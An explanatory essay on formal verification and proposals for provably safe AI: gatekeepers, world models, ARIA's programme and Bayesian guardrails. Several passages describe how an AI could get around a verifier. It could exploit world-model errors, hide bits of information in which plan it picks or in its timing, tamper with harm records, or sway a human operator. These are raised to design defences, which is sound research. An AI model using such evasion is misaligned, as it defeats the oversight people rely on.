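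From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tested how well such proofs protect systems against skilled attackers. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work. At the start, a *red team*, a group paid to attack the system, could easily take control of a small quadcopter. After engineers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with formal methods, the red team could no longer take control of it.

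The programme also included an unmanned helicopter, Boeing's Little Bird, with seL4 on one of its computers. The red team had six weeks and control of one section of that computer, a better starting position than most real attackers would have. They could not break out of the section or disturb the helicopter's flight. The kernel isolated the untrusted section from the rest, so not everything on board had to be proved, much as a filter based on a barrier function blocks unsafe actions from an untrusted network. The result is strong evidence that the system resists the kinds of intrusion the red team tried. The test did not cover gusts of wind or wrong sensor readings.

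### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens broke the protection even though both of these properties still held.

The attack depends on what happens after the two sides agree on the key. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message, then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter that must never repeat. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, so an attacker can trigger a resend by blocking the reply. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with the same stream of secret digits as earlier ones. An attacker who can guess the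 content of an earlier packet can compare it with its encrypted form to recover the digits, then use them to decrypt the new packet.

Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) explains that the attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about secrecy remains true. However, the proof did not model when a device installs the key. Finding this omission required comparing the model with what devices do, since neither a better proof checker nor rechecking the proof's steps would have revealed it.

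A proof about the compiled program leaves less room for such omissions, because the program's instructions include everything it does with a key. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google used AI agents to write such a proof for libsignal, the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines, which the proof checker Lean accepted. The proof links properties of the protocol, such as the secrecy of past messages after a later break-in, to the unmodified code. People still have to trust the approximately 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proof relies on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the theorem covers a test program for conversations between two people, not all of libsignal.

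### Claude and the 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about code took too much effort for most projects. The work on seL4 took about 20 person-years. AI has sharply reduced the effort needed, and ARIA, a British research agency that funds guaranteed safe AI, has also turned towards software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest project so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem. In a few weeks, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as reading images or compressing files.

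The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on huge numbers of random inputs. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more *fuzz harnesses*, short test programs that pass the input to some of the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 harnesses. Each proof shows that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

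Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, and a single bad one may be enough for an attacker. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the theorems therefore apply to patched versions of the libraries, not the ones people had installed.

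The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody needs to read them, because the core of the proof checker Rocq checks every step. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the approach OSS-Verify, people must still trust that the model of the processor and of Linux matches real machines. They must also trust that Rocq, the compiler that built it and the computer it ran on are sound.

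The theorems cover only programs that run on RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, do one thing at a time, and contain all their library code in a single file. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in nearly all laptops and phones, with a different version of the standard C library. On those systems, the same source code becomes different instructions, which the theorems do not cover.

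*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much longer the list of assumptions becomes on a common machine. The standard C library for x86 chooses among several versions of a function depending on the processor. On the researchers' machine, the version that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while the simpler library for RISC-V needs 14. Their proof of one complete program assumes that the processor matches the one in their development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem allows the program to crash during startup, but once the main part begins, every run must end as specified.

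The specification also limits what the proof guarantees. A photo library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. Some harnesses require more, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and the proof then covers that too. But a harness calls the library's functions in one particular way, and an application that calls them in a different order, or from two threads at once, may still crash. *Pre-QED* doubts that fuzz harnesses describe a program's surroundings well, because they were written for testing. However, the harnesses already existed, and writing new specifications for 123 libraries would have taken a lot of work and could easily have introduced mistakes.

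Recent bugs in verified software have come from these trusted parts. In 105 million runs of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a tester found no memory errors in the proved code. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the tester's account of two bugs outside the proofs. One was in code that had no specification, and it let an attacker stall the program. The other was a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a verified cryptography library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in the layer that stands in for special processor instructions. Symbolic Software is a critic of the library's developers.

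Such cases have made specialists more careful about the word "verified". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified. Otherwise, Keles argues, AI will produce many proofs that are correct but trivial, and readers can no longer rely on an author's reputation to rule this out. Bhargavan (2026), whose company Cryspen develops verified cryptography, likewise recommends in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers state which specification they used and what they trust.

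For a learned controller, proofs about compiled code could turn much of the fourth group of assumptions into theorems. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues used such proofs on a small scale, without AI, in *VeriPhy* (2018). Their tool takes a controller proved safe in KeYmaera X and produces machine code, with a proof that the safety result still holds when the computer's arithmetic replaces real numbers. They ran the code on an ordinary ground robot. The proof still assumes that the robot's surroundings behave as the equations require, so the program checks the sensor readings against the model as the robot drives.

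## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe against a world model

The equations for VeriPhy's ground robot describe little more than its position and speed. An AI system that plans a country's electricity supply or designs medicines affects the world in many more ways, and nobody has equations for all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending formal guarantees to such systems anyway, mainly because testing can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also cites the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

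### The world model, the specification and the verifier

Guaranteed safe AI combines an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It replaces the dynamics model in the earlier proofs, which also used a safety specification and a verifier. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan for tomorrow's electricity supply, and the output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. This arrangement, often called a *gatekeeper*, works like the barrier-function filter in the vehicle.

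In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The model is stochastic if the set contains one distribution and nondeterministic if it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, but many useful models lie in between. For example, if forecasters know only that the chance of a storm is between 10 and 30 per cent, the set contains every distribution in that range. The specification assigns each pairing of an AI system with a world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the highest possible probability of a blackout. If a storm would cause a blackout under the proposed plan and nothing else would, that number is 0.3. The verifier calculates or bounds the number, and the plan passes if the result is within the permitted range.

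Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. In their proposal, the verifier must give a quantitative result, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches a correct bound given more computing power. The world model should cover all future effects of the AI and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification, using a sound over-approximation of those effects where feasible.

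The requirement for the world model is the hardest to meet. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the specification was d ≥ 0, so the model had to include only what could change d. If the specification is that no human comes to harm, almost anything could be relevant.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column of the table lists what people would still have to trust.

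| Level | World model | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | The world will resemble the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Its predictions, including those for new situations |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously enough | The tests would reveal any important mistake |
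| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws, and the description of what they apply to |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

The proofs about learned controllers fall at several points on this scale. The network that generated runway images for the taxiing aircraft is a Level 1 model. The ACAS Xu properties that concern a single calculation by the network are at Level 5, because they do not cover where the aircraft will go. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand at Level 4 or 5. But by their own definition, an equation such as "speed falls at 8 metres per second squared" is at Level 3 at best until somebody proves that it follows from physics.

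Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, one that holds in every possible world, but it suits only specifications that do not depend on the world, such as putting a list in the right order. A Level 5 verifier with a specification about harm would reject every message, because in some conceivable world even the word "hello" sets off a bomb. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

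Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a human-readable program when the environment is too complex to model by hand. This could reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly Level 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program. Another method assigns probabilities to many candidate models instead of choosing one.

### Proofs that start from physics

Tegmark and Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, the world model would rest on the basic laws of physics, and a proof would connect those laws to the simpler descriptions that engineers use.

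A coarse model is a *sound abstraction* of a real system if it allows every change the system can make, as described in the model's terms. Suppose a model describes a water tank only by which 10-cubic-metre range its volume falls in. If the real tank can go from 305 cubic metres to 240 in an hour, the model must allow a move from "300 to 310" to "240 to 250" in that time. Proofs that models are sound abstractions can be chained, linking a model of a fluid to one of molecules, and that model to one of atoms. Physics is incomplete, but its gaps concern conditions, such as those involving quantum gravity, that do not affect today's AI systems. The specification must also require that the AI system never enters conditions where the known laws might fail.

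Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this first to hardware. Sensors, memory devices and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and with a mechanism that reveals tampering and erases the device's secret keys. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Their examples include a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations.

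Dalrymple and colleagues expect the amount of computation required to be one of the main obstacles. Knowing the laws of physics also does not establish what is inside a particular device. Ohm's law holds in a cracked wire, but a proof that assumes the wire is intact does not apply to it. Someone still has to inspect the chip or trust the factory, as with the verified processors described earlier.

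### Familiar assumptions and new ones

Every group of assumptions behind a learned controller has a counterpart in these proposals.

| Assumption | Learned controller | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Full braking slows the vehicle by at least 4 metres per second squared | The world model covers every effect relevant to the specification |
| Sensing | The distance reading is off by at most 1 metre | The true starting state is among those the proof covers |
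| Smoothness | Braking strength changes by at most 2 per metre of road | Learned parts of the world model stay accurate between the cases in their data |
| Randomness | New pedestrians behave like the recorded ones | The true probabilities lie within the model's ranges, even after the AI has changed the world |
| Execution | The vehicle's chip computes what the proof describes | The verifier runs correctly and nothing gets around it |

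The assumption about randomness is harder to defend for advanced AI than for pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say developers should assume conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

Human behaviour is a much larger part of the problem than it was for a car. A model of people that was both accurate and understandable would itself be close to a general AI, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a nondeterministic model, which means the proof must cover everything people might do.

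A gust of wind does not depend on the proof, but an AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find exactly those for which the world model is wrong. The AI might also hide information in its choice of plan. If ten million timetables meet the specification, the choice among them can carry about 23 bits, enough for nearly five letters. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

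Engineers can often make an answer unique by asking for the cheapest timetable and setting a rule for breaking ties. But proving that no cheaper timetable exists is usually much harder than proving that a given timetable is safe. A commenter on Ammann's post noted that the AI could still send signals through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Another asked what share of economically valuable work would fit such a restriction.

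The word "harm" is also new. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but people disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice harms someone can depend on facts about their life that no model includes. An AI could satisfy a simpler substitute without preventing harm. For example, if a specification measures harm by hospital admissions, the AI could keep sick people away from hospitals. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do.

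### Exact models and sound models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 had formally verified software, but the proof covered errors in the code, not the descent through the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about an AI in the physical world will cover only a rough approximation of that world, and only for short periods.

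A second objection is that a world model would need detailed data about the starting state. To predict how a virus affects a person, for example, it would need such data about that person's body. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says a world model does not solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing possible threats and examining each one directly.

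Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a model has to be sound, not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The model also does not need complete data about the initial conditions, because a proof can cover every starting state within a range.

This answers the strict form of the objection about starting states. The proofs about braking cars already work this way, using a range of distances and speeds instead of exact values. The range must still contain the true values, so it has to be wider when people know less about them.

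One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that beats most human players. Google DeepMind trained it in a simulator that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The example shows that a simple model can be very useful. But, as Ammann points out, nobody has proved a limit on the springs' error, so the model is not known to be sound.

### Two AI systems at a waterworks

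The reply depends on whether a world model can be broad enough to be sound and still narrow enough to be useful. The answer can differ between two AI systems in the same building, as in a hypothetical waterworks.

The first AI controls a pump that fills the town's storage tank. The tank must always hold between 200 and 900 cubic metres. Once an hour the AI sets the pump to a rate u, between 0 and 120 cubic metres an hour. The model of human behaviour is as wide as possible: everybody in town may open or close any tap at any moment. But the outlet pipe cannot carry more than 100 cubic metres an hour. If the tank holds x now, it will hold between x + u − 100 and x + u in an hour. Both figures must be within the limits, so the verifier accepts a pump rate if

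300 − x ≤ u ≤ 900 − x.

The pump can always meet this condition. When the tank holds 200 cubic metres, the pump must run at 100 or more, and at 900 it must stop. The range from 200 to 900 is therefore a safe set, and the guarantee would hold even if the whole town deliberately tried to empty the tank. Between 300 and 780 cubic metres the verifier accepts every pump rate, so the AI can pump when electricity is cheap.

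The guarantee assumes that the pipe limits how fast water can leave the tank, which engineers can measure, and it assumes nothing about psychology. If a burst main could let out 200 cubic metres an hour, the tank would lose 80 an hour with the pump at full power, and even a tank holding 900 cubic metres would fall to 200 in less than nine hours.

The second AI gives written advice to the operator on duty, who can open a valve that drains the tank. The specification forbids any message that leads to the town losing its water. Suppose the world model includes only two possible responses, following the advice or ignoring it. The verifier then only has to check that the advised action is safe. But a real operator may misread a message or react to it in anger, so this model is unsound.

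The obvious way to make the model of the operator sound is to let the operator do anything after any message. The operator may then open the drain after reading "all is well" or after receiving no message at all. The verifier therefore has to reject every message, and silence too, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

Comparing the message with silence does not help. Under this model, the highest probability that the operator opens the drain is 1 after any message or after silence. Subtracting one from the other always gives zero, so even "open the drain now" passes. If the verifier instead compares the worst case after a message with the best case after silence, the difference is always 1 and every message fails. The model contains no information about how words affect people, so no calculation based on it can separate good advice from bad.

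A useful guarantee needs a limit on that effect, for instance that a message raises the chance of the drain being opened by at most one in a million. By the formula for failure-free trials, supporting that limit with 99.9999% confidence would take about 13.8 million trials, using messages like those the AI will send once deployed. An AI that chooses its words to persuade might send messages very different from the ones tested. One commenter on Ammann's post suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows the number.

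The waterworks could instead install a lock that keeps the drain shut while the tank supplies the town. The lock would make every message safe with respect to the drain, even though no one had verified the AI's advice.

Ammann accepts much of this. The approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is not promising for chatbots. It can handle individual people's choices when they average out. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 2-kilowatt kettle, and each kettle is on with probability 5 per cent. If the households act independently, their total demand will almost certainly stay below 1.3 megawatts, whereas a nondeterministic model would have to allow for 20 megawatts. The households do not act independently at half-time in a football final, when many of them make tea at the same time.

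### The dispute about DNA machines

Critics and supporters have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson believes that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire body through several years of life. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

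In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says the 2023 paper meant something much easier. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. The world model would then have to describe the machine but no biology. The board would have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless. This design therefore moves part of the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but to people who can examine one sequence at a time.

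The critics' objection does apply to an example in the 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. Verifying this requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

Ammann proposes a condition of intermediate difficulty. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

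The test's soundness still depends on assumptions about biology. Some viruses, such as dengue, can enter immune cells with the help of antibodies that connect the virus to the cell, so checking two proteins at a time could miss a route that involves three. The test also does not address toxins, which can kill without a virus. People may be able to fix these gaps once they find them.

### Assumptions that every method makes

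Supporters also argue that the objection about models applies to any strategy for safe AI, since every strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, because testers assume that the future will resemble their tests and seldom write down which similarities they expect.

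It is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds, whose list of threats would also be explicit. A proof adds to such a list by showing that the written assumptions are enough to imply the specification. A list may leave out a necessary assumption without anyone noticing, whereas a verifier will reject a proof with a missing premise. But if the model leaves out an entire action, as happened with the Wi-Fi handshake, the verifier can still accept the proof.

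Dalrymple and colleagues also argue in the 2024 paper that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might accept. Chess programs beat every human even though nobody has worked out the result of perfect play. Similarly, an AI could be good at predicting the world without anyone being able to write down a sound model of it.

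In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful near-future AI when arguing that they matter. Ammann answers this kind of criticism by arguing that many narrow applications could together secure power grids, water supplies and software, which would limit the damage that a hostile AI or person could do. Omohundro makes the stronger claim that, without a proof, a complex system very probably has weaknesses and powerful AI will find them. If Omohundro is right, proofs are urgent wherever people can produce them, but that does not make proofs about human behaviour possible.

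Dickson also predicted that AI would help write proofs, but that help with models and specifications would arrive too late. AI can now write proofs, as the work on libsignal and the 123 libraries showed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the breakthrough to the frontier models of late 2025 and warns that people must now review specifications more carefully than ever.

Specifications remain the weaker point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on the formal verification of plans made by language-model agents. When software translates ordinary language into formulas, the syntax is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong. "Ask before deleting a file" might become a formula that is satisfied if the agent asks afterwards. The verifier would then approve the wrong behaviour with a valid proof. In one of the reviewed studies, blocking most of an agent's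 unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete tasks safely.

### The impossibility argument

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that mathematics rules out lasting guarantees for general AI. The argument begins with Rice's theorem of 1953. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

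To see why, take any program and add a final instruction that opens a dangerous valve. The new program opens the valve only if the original one finishes. An algorithm that always recognised dangerous programs could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a verifier that gives the right answer about every program. A gatekeeper can reject any program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but it will not approve one that is unsafe according to its model. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such a design and objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but this limitation makes the AI less useful without making it less safe. The paper also concedes that an algorithm can check any fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though this may take impossibly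 long.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system that rewrites itself whether its next change will preserve its safety status, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

A small example shows that this conclusion does not follow. A system computes a function f on the whole numbers, where f(0) is the position of a valve and 0 means shut. Each time the system modifies itself, f(0) becomes f(0) + f(1), f(1) stays the same, and every other value rises by 1. Some safe systems become unsafe under this rule. For example, if f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the valve opens at the next modification. The rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can classify every possible starting system correctly.

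But if all the values start at 0, f(0) and f(1) stay at 0 forever and the valve never opens, even though the system's other outputs never stop changing. This can be proved in two lines. The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but engineers need a proof for only one system, which they can design to make the proof possible.

Another theorem in the paper shows that a changing system can deceive any verifier that tests its behaviour on finitely many inputs and approves whenever that behaviour is correct. This is a sound warning about testing, but a proof checker can use the text of the program. For example, if a program ignores its input and always outputs zero, reading it is enough to know what it does on infinitely many inputs.

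Two other papers find related limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces one to cases that contain more information than a fixed proof system can handle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states another in its title. But a gatekeeper only needs to certify enough safe programs to be useful. These results count against certifying an arbitrary AI once and then letting it rewrite itself unchecked, but Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to approve each output.

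### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to build the kind of system the 2024 paper describes. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

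In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing and checking models and proofs, and might demonstrate them with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

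ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that work was meant to demonstrate a safer way of providing powerful AI than a general chat service. Rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Smaller projects already running, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could finish. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

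Ammann completed the change in the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity and move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

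Cybersecurity has the same advantage as the pump at the waterworks. A proof about a firewall can assume that an attacker may send any sequence of bytes, which is the widest possible model of human behaviour over that connection, and the guarantee can still be useful. The world model is mainly a description of a processor, which engineers can compare with the real one. The proof does not cover an attacker who phones an employee and asks for the password.

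ARIA expects AI agents to write most of the proofs. Ammann writes that as they do, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to human reviewers.

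## Spreading belief over many world models

Even a carefully audited world model may be the wrong one, so Dalrymple and colleagues also consider keeping many candidates at once. Each candidate, or *theory*, assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm after every action. A *prior* gives each theory a weight before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new weights form the *posterior*.

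Suppose a waterworks has two theories about an old main. Either the pipe is sound and leaks on 1 per cent of days, or it is corroded and leaks on 5 per cent. The waterworks gives the sound pipe a prior weight of 0.9 and the corroded pipe 0.1. A leak on the first day changes these weights to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which become 0.64 and 0.36 when rescaled to sum to 1. A second leak the next day raises the weight of the corroded pipe to 0.74.

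A *guardrail*, another name for a gatekeeper, could average the theories' harm probabilities using these weights. Suppose the AI proposes raising the water pressure, which causes harm with probability 0.001 in a sound pipe and 0.2 in a corroded one. The average under the prior weights is about 0.021, but the true risk is nearly ten times that if the pipe is corroded. A more cautious guardrail rejects an action if its harm probability is too high under any plausible theory, but this requires a rule for which theories count as plausible.

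### The Bayesian oracle bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that two such rules work under stated conditions. Both proofs assume that the true theory, which generated the data, is in the set and has a prior weight above zero.

One rule applies when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it assigns to the action, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. As independent data accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds every other weight. From then on, the estimate is at least as high as the true theory's harm probability. To see why, let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the picked theory, and w\* and h\* those of the true theory.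 The picked theory has the largest product, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. Since w\* ≥ w, we have w\*h ≥ wh ≥ w\*h\*, and dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

The theorem guarantees that this point comes, but not when. Engineers cannot tell whether it has passed, because they do not know which theory is true. Before then, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.1 and gives harm a probability of 0.3, while a false one has weight 0.8 and gives 0.05. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.03 for the true theory and 0.04 for the false one, so the guardrail picks the false theory and puts the risk at one sixth of its true value.

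An AI that chooses its own actions influences what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The true theory's weight may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The reciprocal of this weight is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. Ville's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never drops below δ times its prior weight. For a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that lower bound is 0.0005.

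For such data, the guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability that any of the kept theories gives. If α is below the floor, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability for every action at every time.

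Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory. Under a common kind of prior, a theory that takes k bits to write down has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, its prior weight is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to account for almost every theory that the data have not firmly excluded, including some in which harmless actions cause disasters. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with calculating the weights for realistic sets of theories.

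Their experiment shows the trade-off on a small scale. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns and tries to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories, one of which is true. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as the simple weighted average. The theorem's guarantee applies only when α is at most 1/1,024, where the guardrail is very cautious.

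Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it limited risk to 0.1 per action, because the risk built up over 25 turns.

Keeping several theories also helps when an AI could falsify the records that supply the harm data. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when somebody records harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can separate them. A small enough α keeps both. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

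### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In practice, a trained neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and training might produce a network that systematically understates harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training method makes that outcome very unlikely. Their predictor takes a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and returns a probability. Its training target is the statement's exact posterior probability given a fixed set of data.

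Most texts enter the data as "this source stated X" rather than as X. The predictor must therefore estimate whether X is true instead of learning to repeat what people write. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, so it is called *disinterested*. During use, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

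The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors by their *loss*, a measure of how far they are from the training target, and states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor after training is at most one in a million.

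The proof takes only a few lines, so the case for safety depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards dangerous effects, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can harm 100 healthy users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

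The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors may well be correlated. A predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery in general could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one mistaken belief. Random settings would still be unlikely to produce such a predictor, but the probability would be far higher than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The word "dangerous" also has a special meaning here. A predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded use has too high a risk of harm under the exact posterior, whatever the real frequency of harm. If the posterior gives too little probability to a hazard, a predictor that reproduces this error perfectly can count as safe. Whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems".

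The guarantee does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, data that somebody selected to cause harm, or AI agents built on top of the predictor. It also needs a separate assumption that the risks from many answers, each acceptable on its own, do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

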